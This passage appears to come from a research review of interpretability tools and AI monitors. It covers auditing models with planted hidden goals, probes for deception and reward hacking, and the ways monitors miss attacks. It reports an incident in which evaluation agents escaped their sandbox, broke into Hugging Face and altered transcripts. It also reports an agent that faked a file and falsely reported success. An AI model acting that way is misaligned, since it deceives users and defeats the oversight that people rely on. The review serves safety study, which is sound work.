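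The contribution of the internal tools is harder to judge, because success depended heavily on access to the training data. Marks and colleagues found that ordinary semantic search of that data was a good baseline. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which made the game repeatable. Their agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own training data but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have served largely as a complicated way to search for those documents.

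In their 2026 NLA experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage by training an NLA and an SAE on generic text only. They then gave them to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win the game, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. In a typical winning run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, applied the NLA to the reply and found text about "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual habits, including adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the reason behind them, and it did not reliably help the agent in any version of the game.

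This is good evidence that an NLA can help, since agents with other interpretability tools almost always failed at the same task. But the researchers had chosen a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The text from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the general idea, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. When the agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, the search worked well by itself and adding the NLA did not improve the results.

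Even a success rate as low as the NLA's can be useful to an auditor who can repeat the audit many times. If ten independent runs each had a 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 75% (1 − 0.87¹⁰), compared with 26% if each run had a 3% chance. The auditor would then have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing tools on one planted motive is not enough to show which work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

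The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was investigating and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

The most successful tools did not use the model's internals. In text completion, the agent gives the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply for it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, which can reveal what kind of conversations it saw in training. Each tool had a basic version and a version in which a helper model wrote many varied inputs and ran them all.

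| Additional tool | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | no | 35.5% |
| Basic text completion, user sampling or prefilling | no | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | no | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | no | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | no | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The helper model made a large difference. The basic tools were no better than chatting, so how researchers set up a technique mattered at least as much as the technique. A poor result for an internal tool might therefore reflect a poor setup, although the researchers spent considerable effort filtering the output of the SAEs and activation oracles.

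Internal tools helped only with the easier models. Among models with the weaker training against confession, using an internal tool raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% for those that had learned their behaviour from documents, but hardly changed it for those that had learned from conversations. Among models with the stronger training, internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. Nobody knows which of these models is most like a future model that hides its aims.

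SAEs brought little benefit overall but made a large difference in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For the easiest of these models, chat alone revealed the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs, and adding an SAE raised this to 8. Activation oracles revealed it in 14 runs, and prefilling with a helper model revealed it in 15.

Agents often had useful evidence but failed to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. An SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they did not have, so agents followed false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between a tool's output and an agent's success the tool-to-agent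 gap, and they expect it may narrow as agents improve. The investigating agent, Haiku 4.5, was relatively weak by the standards of late 2026.

### Asking a model about its activations

Activation oracles were among the better internal tools in AuditBench. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An NLA describes whatever it finds, whereas the user of an oracle can ask directly whether, for example, a model is hiding something. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert an activation v into the oracle's prompt at a placeholder token, using

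h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation at that token. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle can read activations from different sources without separate adjustment.

One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. Another model followed secret instructions written in a simple code. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. When methods that use only inputs and outputs are included, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four tasks.

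Activation oracles are hard to compare fairly with simpler methods because they are themselves capable language models. An oracle can use an activation to reconstruct the nearby text and then answer from that text, which anyone could have read directly. Jakkli and colleagues (2026) found in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* that this explained many apparent successes. The oracles they tested also gave answers too vague to check and made things up when pressed for details.

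*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) showed that part of the poor result came from how researchers had scored the answers. The oracles tended to answer "No" to everything. On one test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its AUC was 0.83, so its relative confidence in "Yes" and "No" contained useful information. Bauer and colleagues also trained better oracles, partly by asking them about what a model would write later instead of the text it had just read. The score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435.

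They also made answers on the secret-word task more reliable by sampling ten answers per case and keeping only the cases where at least 80% of the samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but fewer than a fifth of the cases passed this filter.

An oracle can outperform a model that reads the text. When Bauer and colleagues tested explanations of why a small model was about to backtrack in its reasoning, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, which was higher than the small model scored with the full text. A stronger reader would have been a more demanding baseline. Bauer and colleagues also concede that in many settings people could reach the same conclusion by reading the written reasoning.

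Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues reported that an oracle trained on a model that already has a flaw is unreliable at detecting that flaw. This is another problem for auditors, who may have no unflawed version of a new model to use instead.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools on behaviours that had arisen by themselves, rather than ones researchers had planted, as in auditing games. An AI agent looked for strange responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what caused those responses.

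For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently caused the error.

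The researchers used these experiments to create questions with known answers. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points. Opus 4.8 worked either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

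None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and with either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help. Two of the four researchers, Ong and Kantamneni, had also been joint first authors of the NLA paper.

The tools improved some predictions. In the randomNum case, NLA text mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which pointed towards the misleading names. But other outputs missed the cause or misled Opus 4.8, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but almost never linked the two. The NLA stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

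This helps explain why the same tools succeed in auditing games. When researchers train a narrow flaw into a model, it tends to leave traces that look out of place, such as a secret word that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. An auditor can find the flaw by looking for these traces. A naturally occurring behaviour is often a reaction to something in the prompt, so it may leave no such traces. The good results with planted flaws may therefore overstate how much these tools would help with an ordinary model.

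The paper also raises doubts about NLAs as a source of new ideas. It re-examines the published case studies, including one where NLA text led researchers to the mistranslated training data that caused Claude's replies in Russian. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA may still have saved time by pointing researchers to one of several guesses, but the case studies did not measure this.

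The test was limited because the researchers barred steering and activation patching, which would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus 4.8 was supposed to predict. Most of the behaviours were also simpler than those developers investigate before releasing a model, such as writing code to fool a grader. Still, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues think their result should affect how people read these pre-release investigations. For example, finding that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them otherwise. That is a causal claim, and they advise treating readings of activations as only suggestive evidence for it.

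### What a contest with baselines can miss

Judging internal methods by whether they beat baselines also affects which research gets done. Studying a model's internals is slow, while the competing method may be a prompt someone wrote in an afternoon. If researchers continue only projects that raise a score, they may abandon work that explains something about a model but has no immediate use. For example, the discovery that a small network does modular addition with a Fourier method is among the field's clearest explanations, though it improved no safety measure. Conversely, the steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 was very useful but did not explain how the model recognises a test.

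NLAs could do poorly by both standards. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led the verbaliser to write a particular sentence, so the text does not explain the model's mechanism. If the verbaliser invents a thought, the text could also mislead a safety team.

The DeepMind team replies that a practical task can measure understanding. Researchers who believe they understand a behaviour should be able to predict what will stop it, or to extract a goal that someone else has hidden. The team regrets judging its SAE work by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations, because it learned little from better scores about what SAEs were good for. It also accepts that people can optimise for the wrong task. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

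The reply works for comparing tools, but when a task has a known answer, there is usually an easier way to get it. Anyone able to run Gemma could rename the parameters and see what happened. People most want internal methods for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it. Losing to a baseline on checkable tasks is a bad sign for these questions, but not conclusive, because the baseline may not be available for them. Bauer and colleagues expect activation oracles to be most valuable for models that reason in their activations and leave no written steps to read.

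## What does a monitor need besides an internal signal?

A probe or an activation oracle produces a reading of a model's activations, but the reading doesn't prevent anything by itself. To build a monitor from it, a developer has to define the behaviour to catch, collect labelled examples of it, and choose a threshold above which a score raises an alert. The monitor must be fast enough and use little enough compute to run on everything the model does, and it must be switched on everywhere the model runs. There must also be few enough alerts to handle, and a person or a program has to act on them.

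### A million actions

Suppose that a company's AI agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

harmful actions flagged = 0.99 × 100 = 99

harmless actions flagged = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of alerts that are real = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

The company gets 10,098 alerts, and about 99% of them are false. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take nearly 1,700 hours. The monitor is accurate, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alerts than real ones. If half the actions were harmful, 99% of the same monitor's alerts would be real. Nobody can judge a monitor by its error rates without knowing roughly how common the bad behaviour is.

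Raising a probe's threshold reduces false alarms but makes the probe miss more harmful actions. AUC, the usual score for a probe, is a poor guide to how many more it will miss, because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce far more false alarms than anyone would accept. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, then checked whether the agents' reports to the user matched what they had done. A probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.979, but with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs (19%). It caught 21 (57%) at 2% and all 37 at 5%.

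The unit also matters, because a false alarm rate that looks small per turn can be large per run. Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn but catches per run, and their runs averaged 16 turns. If every innocent turn had an independent 1% chance of setting off the probe, an innocent run of 16 turns would have a 15% chance of at least one alert (1 − 0.99¹⁶). At 5% per turn, the chance would be 56%. The true figures may be lower, because false alarms probably cluster in the same runs.

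### Checking the alerts

A high share of false alerts is tolerable if something can sort them with little effort. Suppose a language model reads each of the 10,098 flagged actions in context, then passes on 95% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 94 real alerts and 100 false ones, which a person could read in 32 hours. The language model reads only about 1% of all actions. But the company now misses six harmful actions instead of one.

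This calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which may be optimistic. A language model may also flag the harmless actions that trigger a probe, such as legitimate security testing. If the second check passed on 10% of the false alerts instead of 1%, about 1,000 would get through, and only one in 12 of the remaining alerts would be real. The second check also can't catch a harmful action that the first one missed.

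Probes suit the first stage because they need so little computation. Monitoring a model with another of similar ability can double the computation required, whereas a probe reuses activations the model has already computed. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* performed about as well as medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the computation. Anthropic found that a linear probe, which added almost no computation, matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model and also worked well as the first of two stages. A probe's score is available while the model is still processing the text, so a developer can stop a reply before the model writes it.

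### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind developed probes of this kind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The findings informed the probes that now run on public versions of Gemini.

The team chose thresholds that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. False alarms on ordinary requests had the largest weight because, as in the calculation with a million actions, attacks are very rare and almost every user is asking about something else.

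The hardest problem was unfamiliar data, especially long prompts. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, but users can give Gemini whole code libraries of up to about a million tokens. A simple linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts because it averages its score over all the tokens, and a one-line request for an attack hardly changes that average. A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens can flag long harmless prompts, because they have many more chances to produce a high score by accident. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The team selected a design that takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages.

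| Test data | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
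| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that build up over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks that a model had disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

On the weighted measure, the selected probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It missed about 3% of attacks when tested on long prompts and known jailbreaks but more than 40% of disguised attacks, so a test that left out disguised attacks would greatly understate how often it fails.

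The team also combined the probe with Gemini. They used the probe's result alone when its score was very high or very low, and had Gemini classify the uncertain cases in between, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either did separately, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Monitors of every kind can be evaded, and Kramár and colleagues do not claim theirs would stop a determined attacker.

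### What counts as deception?

A security expert can read a request and decide whether it asks for help with an attack. Deciding whether a model is deceiving someone is much harder, because the answer depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, because they can rarely be confident that a given case involves such deception.

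A model that makes a false statement may be mistaken, may have learned a reflex, or may be deceiving deliberately. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any idea of what they believe, while a poker player bluffs because of the effect he expects it to have on his opponent. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum. A detector trained on such reflexes might miss deliberate deception, since the two may have little in common inside the model.

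Role-play is another possibility. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility. Only the agent knows about an incident there, and he must answer the President's questions about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. MASK would count this as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write prompts like these, it often named an AI safety researcher.

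A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it kept saying so and was hard to persuade otherwise, but it almost always dropped the MASK roles once it was told to stop role-playing. A researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would be training a probe to detect something other than lying.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw) and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They then trained 13 of their own and used the models' written reasoning to check their beliefs. One believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing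 the user's gender. It used feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. When asked the user's gender directly, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew, then told the user that it had no information.

This is better evidence of a lie than most researchers have had, but the method can only produce lies that people know how to detect in at least one setting, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. The method would exclude a model that also concealed its aims in its written reasoning.

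Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a narrower target. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive. In most of their training examples, the statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so the text alone is enough to label it. A probe with this target is not trained to flag statements that are true but misleading.

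Zhang and colleagues compare an agent's report with the record of what it saw and did, without judging what it believed or intended. In one task, an agent had to forward an email with a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. This second agent got a higher score for completing the task than the honest one. A user would want to know about the substituted file whether or not the agent meant to deceive. But a probe trained on everyday cases like this one may not recognise a model that is concealing a long-term plan.

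### Results on deception and cheating

In the best-known result on detecting deception, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) trained linear probes on contrasting pairs of prompts and reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. In some of Apollo's tests, the model played a trading bot that hides an insider trade from its boss, so part of the result may concern lies told while playing a role.

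Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors on models prompted to lie and models trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Random guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies, the three detectors that did not read the models' written reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. Across 31 open models, all four detectors generally did better on more capable ones. On the 13 models trained to lie, Apollo's type of probe did little better than chance. A new probe, trained on answers to follow-up questions about whether the model had lied, scored 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

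Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, got much better results a few months later with more data and larger probes. They collected 163,016 labelled conversations and trained probes that can combine information from several layers and many tokens. They then tested the probes on agents whose instructions included a hidden task the user had not asked for. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", once with the answer "No" and once with the answer "Yes". They compared the probe's scores for the two answers to remove the effect of anything that would raise or lower both.

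On one set of tests, the best probes reached an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold with 1% false alarms. At that threshold, a probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after a hidden task began than a monitor running on Kimi K3, another large open model.

This is the strongest evidence so far that probes can compete with language models at monitoring agents, but three features of the test favoured the probes or made the task easier. The competing monitors could not read the agents' written reasoning. The agents were following instructions to misbehave. The researchers also set each threshold using the test data, which guarantees a false-alarm rate of 1%. A company has to set its threshold in advance, on data that may differ from the data in actual use, and Apollo's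 result shrank at this step. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

They also tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial of the same goal, but only one was lying. The text didn't show which, but a probe separated the two with an AUC of 0.995. On five of the eight models, the probe's AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997. However, a much simpler measure did equally well on the typical model. It involves asking the model whether it answered truthfully and recording how strongly it leans towards "yes" or "no".

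One of the eight was trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, but to behave normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the model gave free users the same denials, the probe flagged only 2% of them. The researchers suggest that the model may not regard the goal as its own when talking to free users. If so, someone who tested the model only as a free user would see few flags, even though it misleads business customers.

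Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, has built probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. The company computed a direction for cheating from simple artificial code examples. It says that its probes work well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when they read the written reasoning.

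The direction is also active on ordinary web text about cheating, such as a passage on computer makers who design machines to do well in speed tests. Goodfire takes this as evidence that the direction represents a real concept. It also shows that the direction responds to cheating as a topic, the same problem as with a feature labelled "deception". False alarms matter less here than in the million-action example because the behaviour is so common. If half of all runs contain it, and a probe catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 95% of its alerts will be real. If only one run in 10,000 contains it, fewer than one alert in 500 will be real. Goodfire's definition is also broad. Its examples include a model that recognises an evaluation, reasons about hidden tests or copies a solution from memory. Success at detecting these is weak evidence of how well the probes would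 detect rare sabotage.

### Why not just read the written reasoning?

Results from Cooney and colleagues suggest that, for now, a language model that reads another model's written reasoning is a strong competitor to any probe. The main argument for internal monitors is that written reasoning may become less informative. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that training had accidentally put pressure on what models write in their reasoning, as well as evidence that models can do increasingly long tasks without writing any reasoning. Goodfire cites OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra as a sign that newer models are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals.

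*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained open models with flawed rewards until they exploited the flaw in at least 59% of coding tasks and 93% of two other kinds of task. Control models did so 5% of the time on average. A monitor that read the models' reasoning to identify the cheating never scored above 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor raised the scores by only about 0.1, so most of the difficulty came from what the models had written, not from the monitor's ability to read it.

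A probe can still work when a model's written reasoning is uninformative or absent. But the probe may depend on written reasoning through its training labels. If researchers label a response as deceptive only when the model wrote down its intent, the probe may learn to detect that kind of writing. It could then fail when the model doesn't write down its intent, which is when people want to use it. Smith and colleagues therefore want tests on deception that models do not put into words, but researchers would again have to find a way to label it.

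### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models worked in closed environments without internet access, but they found a way out. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately became involved, sharing discoveries on an improvised message board they had set up inside a service for downloading software. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass the test.

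According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had language models monitoring written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

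That is plausible, because the agents were often very open about what they were doing. One wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and continued. But the claim is about the current system, and OpenAI also says it used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor improved with hindsight will do better on the incident than one built beforehand.

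More warning would also not have been enough, since OpenAI had warnings that it did not act on. An internal team noticed an agent using the message board in late May, and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff traced the alert to agents using the message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI's technical report adds that after the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the company took the affected service offline and closed the weaknesses it had found. The people in charge of the response did not know how significant the message board was. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

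Nobody is known to have examined the model's activations. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the outside investigators had no access to the main model and that their 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability". He makes a reasonable case for an internal signal, because the agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and the investigators found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But a probe would have helped only if OpenAI had run it on these evaluations and somebody had stopped the agents when it raised an alert. In June, the company had more easily obtained evidence of the same activity and let the evaluation continue.

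OpenAI's changes mostly address these two failures. It now isolates its test environments more strictly and requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to shut evaluations down automatically if nobody responds.

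A rule like this makes the false-alarm rate matter even more. In the million-action example, a monitor without a second check would raise about 10,000 false alarms, each of which could lead staff to halt legitimate research. With the second check, it would raise fewer than 200 alarms, and nearly half of them would be real.

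## What does it take to turn a finding into a better model?

A monitor can stop one bad action, but the model remains just as likely to attempt another. To repair the model, developers have to find the cause of the behaviour, change it, make the change last without damaging anything else, and decide what the model should do instead. Mechanistic interpretability helps most with finding the cause. It can't determine what the model should do, because that depends on values. For example, a complete map of a model's internals might show why it refuses to discuss overdoses with a nurse, but developers would still have to decide whether it should refuse.

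Researchers disagree about how far the field has got with the other steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, survey more than 200 papers and present repair as a pipeline in which researchers find the responsible component, adjust it, and get a model that is safer, more capable or more efficient. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, describe "mounting concern" that much of the field's work has had no practical impact. They propose judging a finding by how concrete a decision it supports outside interpretability research and how well it has been validated.

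### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a repair should go where the cause is, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

To locate a fact, they used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", to which it gives a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability comes back:

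tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) ÷ (p original − p noised)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be (0.5 − 0.001) ÷ (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.54. A researcher would conclude that those layers carry much of the information about where the Space Needle is.

The main method for changing a fact was ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If locating a fact helped with editing it, edits should have worked best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, where people normally apply ROME to this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

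ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left few failures for tracing to predict. They therefore tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. Tracing results were related to success in only one of them, which they had designed to resemble the tracing procedure. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

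One plausible explanation is that a transformer's layers all add to the same running sum, so an edit at one layer can outweigh a fact stored at another. This is enough to change an answer, but it is more worrying for unlearning, where developers want to remove dangerous knowledge, because the original may still be in the model and another prompt could bring it out.

### Right answers inside, wrong answers outside

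A probe can sometimes read the right answer from a model's activations while the model itself gives the wrong one. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 400 short medical cases. Doctors had judged that 144 of them involved a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. The open model Qwen 2.5 7B spotted 65 of the hazards (45%). A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

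The researchers then tried to correct the model's mistakes using its internals. They computed a steering vector from the difference between its average activations on hazards it caught and hazards it missed. They also tried patching along a similar direction, amplifying SAE features associated with hazards, and adjusting Steerling-8B, a different model that routes its computation through thousands of labelled medical concepts.

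| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts suppressed | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts suppressed | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, SAE features amplified | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, patching at the highest strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector at the highest strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

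The steering vector did best, raising the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80 out of 144. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five misses but caused five new ones, no better than a random direction. These counts cover only the hazards. A vector that made the model more likely to flag any case as a hazard would also correct some misses, but it would cause more false alarms.

The gap between what the model represents and what its answers convey is probably smaller than the 53 percentage points that Basu and colleagues report. They subtracted the share of hazards the model reported (45%) from a probe's AUC (98.2%), which measures how well the probe ranks cases, not the share of hazards it detects. The program that scored the model's answers also missed some good advice, such as telling the reader to contact the patient's doctor. A better version of the program raised the model's score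 to 73%.

The probe's task may also have been easy. A doctor wrote half of the cases, and two-thirds of those were hazards. The other half were real messages from patients, of which 6% were hazards. A probe that could tell only which half a case came from would have an AUC of about 0.83. The SAE's failure is weak evidence about SAEs in general, because the team trained it on about 63,000 tokens, while other researchers use 100 million or more. It also had 1,455 features active on an average token, too many to count as sparse.

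Goodfire's study of factual errors, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. The open model Gemma-3-12B wrote up to 256 corrections of each of its mistakes, and the best was chosen using grades from either Gemma itself or a probe on its activations. The corrections chosen using Gemma's grades, on a scale of 1 to 10, were right nearly 15 percentage points less often than those chosen using the probe. Part of this difference may come from the probe's training, since the probe had learned from labelled examples and Gemma had only an instruction.

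In both studies, the model may not have used the information that the probe could read. According to a May 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, two features can be active on the same prompt while only one affects the output, because they connect to different features in later layers. A language model that was shown those connections was modestly better at predicting which features would work for steering. For now, it may be more practical to leave the model's answer unchanged and use the probe separately to flag doubtful cases for a person, as Basu and colleagues suggest.

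### A repair that worked

Finding the cause of a behavior can lead to an effective intervention. In the November 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who say they intend harm. The model answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when a statement of harmful intent came before each question.

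The model might have come to treat the wrong answer as true. To check, the researchers used a feature that is normally active on correct answers. In 93% of cases, the feature was still more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one, so the model seemed to retain the information about which answer was correct.

The problem arose while Haiku was selecting an answer. Haiku has attention heads that find the correct answer and carry its letter forward. After a harmful statement, these heads attended about equally to both answers, and often slightly more to the wrong one. So the model wasn't selecting the right answer as usual and then switching to the wrong one in its final layers.

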